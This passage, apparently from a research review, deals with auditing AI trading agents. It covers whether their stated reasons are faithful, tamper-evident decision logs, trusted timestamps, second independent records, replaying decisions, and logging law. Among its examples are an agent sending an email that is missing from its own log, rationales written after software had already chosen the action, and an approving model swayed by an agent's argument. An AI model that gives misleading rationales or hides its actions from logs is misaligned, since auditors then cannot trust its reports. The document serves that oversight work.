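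The remaining differences come from the researchers' measurement methods. A probe placed just before the answer will usually detect that answer, and a probe without a text-only comparison may be detecting that the prompt makes the choice obvious. Han and colleagues tested two models on two tasks with the same method to separate the effects of model and task, but some of their probes failed to train properly on the logic puzzles, so they could not complete the comparison. The task-based explanation fits the evidence best, but nobody has tested it properly yet.

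### Early decisions and evidence already read

As with the forced forecasts, a decision made before the written reasoning can still depend on evidence the agent has read. If the trading agent opens the filing at 09:58, decides to buy at 09:59 and starts writing its reasoning at 10:00, its rationale could correctly cite the filing as a reason for the decision.

Mendi and Bent's results show that a model can encode the type of situation it faces before it starts to reason. In their conversations, the agent might need to correct a fact, define a term, supply data, identify a source or summarize the discussion. Before the reasoning, a probe identified which of the five applied with 50.6% accuracy, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 33.5%. These results don't show that the model used the information to decide.

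An early decision is more worrying if it comes before the evidence. Agents often alternate between reasoning and calling tools, so a decision made before the final reasoning may still come after several searches. The reviewer should compare the agent's state just before and just after the filing enters its context. If the agent had already decided to buy at 09:57, before it saw the filing, the decision can't have come from the filing.

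Even if the agent planned to buy before opening the filing, the filing could still have stopped the purchase. The agent may have checked it for bad news and gone ahead because it found none. Removing the filing might then change nothing, so the reviewer should also replace it with one that reports a large loss. In the missing-record tests, agents acted much less often when a changed record ruled the action out. If the trading agent also holds back after reading about a loss, the filing mattered as a check, but a rationale that gives rising profits as the original reason for buying would still be wrong.

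## Records that let someone else check

To test an agent's stated reason for a decision, a reviewer has to know exactly what information the agent received, when the agent received it and how the agent was configured. These details usually come from a decision record kept by the firm that runs the agent, and the firm may have an interest in the result. The record has to include all of these details, and the reviewer needs a way to check it without having to trust the firm.

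### What the record has to contain

Different questions about a decision call for different information:

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Had the evidence arrived? | The exact text that entered the context, its source and arrival time, and the time of the order |
| Did the evidence make a difference? | Everything in the context, in order, plus the model version, settings, tool definitions and tool results |
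| Does the evidence support the action? | The cited passage, the version of the document, and the policy in force |
| Where did the rationale come from? | The original text, when it was written and by which model, and any discarded drafts |
| Who allowed the action? | The approval, what the approver saw, and the exact order it covered |
| What happened? | The order as sent and the broker's confirmation |

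The harness should store each request exactly as it sent it, because a small error in one logged field can spoil a test. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the software for one set of experiments logged a temperature of zero for Claude models but never sent them a temperature setting. Anyone who relied on those logs would have rerun the models with the wrong setting.

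A missing field can make a question impossible to answer. Suppose a person must approve every order above $100,000, but the log has no field for approvals. A reviewer can't tell from the log whether any large order broke the rule, however many other events it contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point and treats "undecidable" as a separate verdict from "complied" and "violated".

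Sometimes a check depends on how two log entries are connected. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes one agent that is allowed to read confidential information about a deal and another that is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. It would be a breach if the confidential information reached the traders, but a log that lists only the reading and the sending can't show whether it did.

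Ren and colleagues propose storing such connections as labelled links. In their fictional example of an Nvidia trade, a link called "uses_context" joins the order to the agent's saved note. The name overstates the connection, because the link shows that the note was available to the agent but not that it influenced the order.

Even a record that allows a perfect rerun may not be enough to judge the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk, goes through because only scores of 0.75 or more trigger a review, and later proves fraudulent. A rerun would give 0.72 again but wouldn't show whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment.

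Ren and colleagues checked published studies of trading agents for five elements needed to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, so the details are provisional. The review covered only published research, and trading firms may keep fuller records privately.

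### How a hash chain exposes changes

Many proposals protect the log with a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. The same data always give the same code, and no one knows a practical way to find different data that give the same code under a modern function such as SHA-256.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a typical chain. Each entry gets a number, and its hash covers that number, the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

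hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is that entry's hash, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. For the invented trade, the chain might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58, opened the filing | Starting value | 7c1… |
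| 2 | 10:00, wrote the rationale | 7c1… | e42… |
| 3 | 10:02, sent the order | e42… | 90b… |

To check the log, a reviewer's software recomputes every hash, starting at the first entry, and reports the first one that doesn't match. If someone has changed 09:58 to 09:50, the first entry no longer hashes to 7c1. If they also replaced that hash, the second entry no longer matches, because its hash was computed from 7c1. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash.

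Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain so that it still passes the check. They can also cut entries off the end, since a shorter chain is still valid. The operator therefore has to store a copy of the latest hash where the operator can't alter it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that blocks overwriting, or a public log. If the chain in the log no longer produces the saved hash, someone has changed the chain.

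A digital signature doesn't solve this problem by itself. It shows that the holder of a particular key signed the log, but a firm that holds the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's log-checking service for its cloud. The service works only if the user trusts Amazon as the operator, so it is no help in a dispute with Amazon.

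### What a trusted timestamp adds

A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. The usual procedure, set out in an internet standard called RFC 3161, has four steps:

1. The firm computes the hash of the record.
2. It sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which never sees the record itself.
3. The service adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.
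4. A reviewer later recomputes the hash from the record and checks the service's signature.

A firm can save money by timestamping many records at once. It hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A timestamp on that final hash, called a Merkle root, covers the whole batch. *Mandato* (2026) uses this method and proposes timestamps from providers qualified under EU law, which gives such timestamps a legal presumption of integrity.

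Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, stresses that a timestamp gives only the latest time at which a record could have been created. Suppose the firm stamps its log every hour, and the 11:00 stamp covers an entry saying that the agent opened the filing at 09:58. The firm could have invented that entry at 10:45, after the order at 10:02. A stamp obtained at 10:01 would prove that the entry existed before the order, but not that the harness had shown the filing to the model.

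### Intact logs that are false or incomplete

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain can catch a log that was false from the start. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had altered the entries after the harness wrote them.

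Records can also lose information without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects them all and prompts the model to send just one, but it doesn't save the model's message or the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5 had tool calls missing from their records. Replaying such a run from its record would leave out text that the model had read.

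Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a reader can't confirm from an agent's own log that the log is complete. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so no one can tell from the log alone which history occurred. Signatures and timestamps don't help, because they cover only the entries that the firm submits.

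The same argument applies to the evidence behind a trade. A log may show that the agent read the company filing, but it can't rule out that the agent also received an insider tip.

The auditor can disprove such a claim with just one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that covers every email. Zhao advises the firm and the auditor to agree beforehand on the policy, the period, the records, who writes each record, and what would count as a violation.

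### A second record from someone else

In Zhao's main example, every outgoing email has to pass through a mail gateway that the agent doesn't control. The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three, even though its hash chain and signature are valid. The auditor knows that the log is missing an email, but not why. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

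Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. They first gave agents' records to readers who had nothing reliable to compare them with. Three models named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so the records were informative. But the readers were poor at spotting records in which the researchers had carefully removed, changed or added one item.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
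|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The researchers also kept a ledger, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model. Software then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two, the ledger or the record. On runs with GPT-5.5, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

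The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the 84 records include the SWE-agent runs with missing tool calls, so the software must have been set to tolerate that gap. The figure is still strong evidence that comparing two records works much better than reading one carefully.

A trading firm already deals with outsiders who could supply a second record. The broker knows which orders arrived, and a data vendor may know which documents it delivered. If the firm uses a hosted model, the provider receives the entire context with every request. A copy stored by the provider would be the best evidence of availability because it would show what the model was given. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies matched the researchers' ledger exactly. A firm that runs its own model has no outside provider and would need to set up an independent gateway.

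Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Where a rationale came from

Even an accurate log can mislead if it stores a rationale without recording how that rationale was produced. Magistrali and Shani (2026) give unusually precise figures for this problem in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*. They studied groups of agents, usually 12, all using the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. In some runs, the agents could read one another's rationales.

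The model wrote an answer followed by a one-sentence reason, but the researchers' software chose the action. It calculated the model's probability of choosing each option, adjusted those probabilities, and used them to draw an action at random. The model could therefore write a reason for escalating an alert while the software recorded a dismissal.

This happened in 27.2% of the 92,874 decisions made by ordinary agents (not the planted adversaries) when rationales were visible. The software discarded the conflicting reasons. In 11.0% of all decisions, it then had the model write a new reason for the action already drawn, and in the other 16.2% it left the reason blank.

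Magistrali and Shani call the new reasons post hoc justifications, and they are, because the software chose the action before the model wrote them. Another agent, however, would see only an action and a sensible reason for it. The remaining rationales, about 73%, were unchanged because they happened to agree with the action drawn. They may not be faithful either, since the model wrote them after its answer.

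The 11.0% depends on this experiment's method and can't be used to estimate how often other systems do this. But any system that retries failed outputs, shortens explanations or asks for a reason after the action could create the same problem. A record should keep every version of a rationale, including the first, and note when it was produced, which model and prompt produced it, and whether the action had already been chosen.

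The record should also show who read the rationale before the action, because it may have influenced them. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested models that approve or block a banking assistant's proposed actions. In one case, the assistant wanted to act on an expired referral offer. One of the models allowed the action in 18 of 20 runs when it could see the assistant's rationale, and in 1 of 20 when it couldn't. Removing the rationale also shortened the input, and this was a single case chosen for closer study. But it shows that an approval may be partly a response to the agent's own argument, so it isn't always an independent check.

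### Replaying a decision

Once the record is good enough, a reviewer can replay the decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes two ways to do this. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and may get different data. In a controlled replay, the harness returns the stored results. A controlled replay is better for testing a past decision, but the agent may make a new request that the stored results don't cover, so the reviewer has to decide beforehand how the harness will respond.

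The reviewer also has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented cases about suspicious transactions and faulty financial data. On the faulty-data cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs 84% of the time, but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time.

In one of these cases, a trade had a negative price. All three runs ended in a decision to quarantine the data, but only one called the tool for alerting a person. Someone who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

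When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in a default, which for these cases was "quarantine". The logs don't show which decisions were defaults, so the model may not have made all three matching decisions.

*DFAH-Bench* repeated the comparison with newer models and more detailed logs. Each model attempted 100 cases three times, and 190 of the 200 sets of runs were complete enough to use. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for the case.

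| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the figures in the last row are close to complete disagreement. Some of the differences were only in the wording of a message, but others changed the evidence. In one case, Claude called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and reached the same decision each time. But in one run, a search found no earlier examples, while the same search with slightly different wording in the other two runs found a summary of 50 similar cases.

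The number of runs matters when comparing such results. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is:

P(all agree) = 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight, so an agent tested more often will look less consistent even if it behaves the same way.

### Why agreement is not faithfulness

An agent might buy the manufacturer's share in all 20 replays and cite the company filing every time, but buy because it recognizes the company's name. In that case, it would also buy without the filing. Replaying identical inputs can't reveal this, because it measures only how much the agent's decisions vary by chance.

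An agent that buys in only 60% of replays with the filing may still be relying heavily on it, if the agent almost never buys when the filing is removed.

Agreement also does not show that a decision was right. *DFAH-Bench* tested two models that approve actions, using 108 invented banking situations. An explicit rule fixed the correct verdict for each situation. The more consistent model gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but was correct in only 54.5% of its usable answers. The other model gave its most common verdict 93.1% of the time and was correct in 82.6% of its usable answers.

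Ren and colleagues report a similar pattern from *Replayable Financial Agents*, where small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. The current version of that paper no longer contains those accuracy figures, so the banking results are better evidence.

Logs that match can also be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the logs of 48 runs by two small models. The runs had matched perfectly before the deletions and still matched afterwards, because the same calls were missing from every log. A check for required tools detected half of the damaged logs, and a comparison with a second log, written as each tool finished, detected all of them. But both logs came from the same running program, so the comparison would have missed an error that affected both.

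### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws on logging protect some of this information but leave the status of prompts and reasoning unclear. The table follows Ren and colleagues' account of these standards and laws.

| Standard or law | Who it covers | What it asks for | Prompts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Developers who choose to use them | A common format for logging agents' steps and tool calls | No duty to keep them |
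| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk AI systems | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Not settled |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Storage that can't be overwritten, or an audit trail that can recreate changed or deleted records | Not settled |
| EU algorithmic trading rules (RTS 6) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Testing, controls before trades, live monitoring and records of activity | No set format for agents' records |

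OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its conventions for AI agents are still in development. These conventions make logs from different systems easier to combine, but they have no standard fields for the date to which each input applies or the intention behind each order, both of which a reviewer of a trade would want.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". As Janssen points out, it doesn't require links between those events, so a log could comply without showing whether confidential information reached a trading desk. The EU has postponed these duties. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Annex III doesn't list algorithmic trading, so the duties may never apply directly to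 a trading agent.

SEC Rule 17a-4 gives records the strongest protection against later changes, but it covers a broker-dealer's official books and may not cover an agent's internal log. It also can't protect information nobody recorded. RTS 6, which has applied since 2018, was written for older algorithms with readable logic, not for agents.

A firm could therefore comply with all of these rules and still be unable to rerun one of its agent's decisions. US guidance on managing the risks of financial models doesn't address this problem, because the version issued in April 2026 doesn't cover AI agents.

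### Cost, privacy and confidentiality

Basic protection for a log adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That is negligible for an agent that spends several seconds reading and writing, though it could matter in very fast trading.

Brömme notes that getting an outside timestamp for each record immediately gives the most precise times, but costs more and reveals more about when the firm is active than stamping records in batches. A firm could stamp routine searches in batches and get an immediate stamp just before each large order, where the exact sequence matters most.

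Replays need the full text of everything the agent read, which may include customers' details, licensed news and the firm's trading strategy. Hashes can protect some of this. *Mandato* stores hashes in place of sensitive values, so the firm can reveal a value later and prove that it hasn't changed. A plain hash wouldn't protect an account number, because an outsider could hash every possible number until one matched. The firm has to add a secret random value to the number before hashing, and keep that random value until the reviewer needs it.

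Privacy law may also require a firm to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter. *aiAuthZ* avoids the conflict by encrypting the sensitive text and storing it separately from the data the hash chain covers. The firm can erase the text when its retention period ends, and the chain will still pass its check.

But after the erasure, the log will prove only that the agent made the decision and what the outcome was. Nobody will be able to replay the decision or test the stated reason, because the evidence will be gone. Keeping a copy with the names removed only partly solves the problem, because hiding a company's name can change a model's judgment, as it did with the stock headlines. For important decisions, the firm could run the removal and substitution tests before it deletes the text and keep the results.
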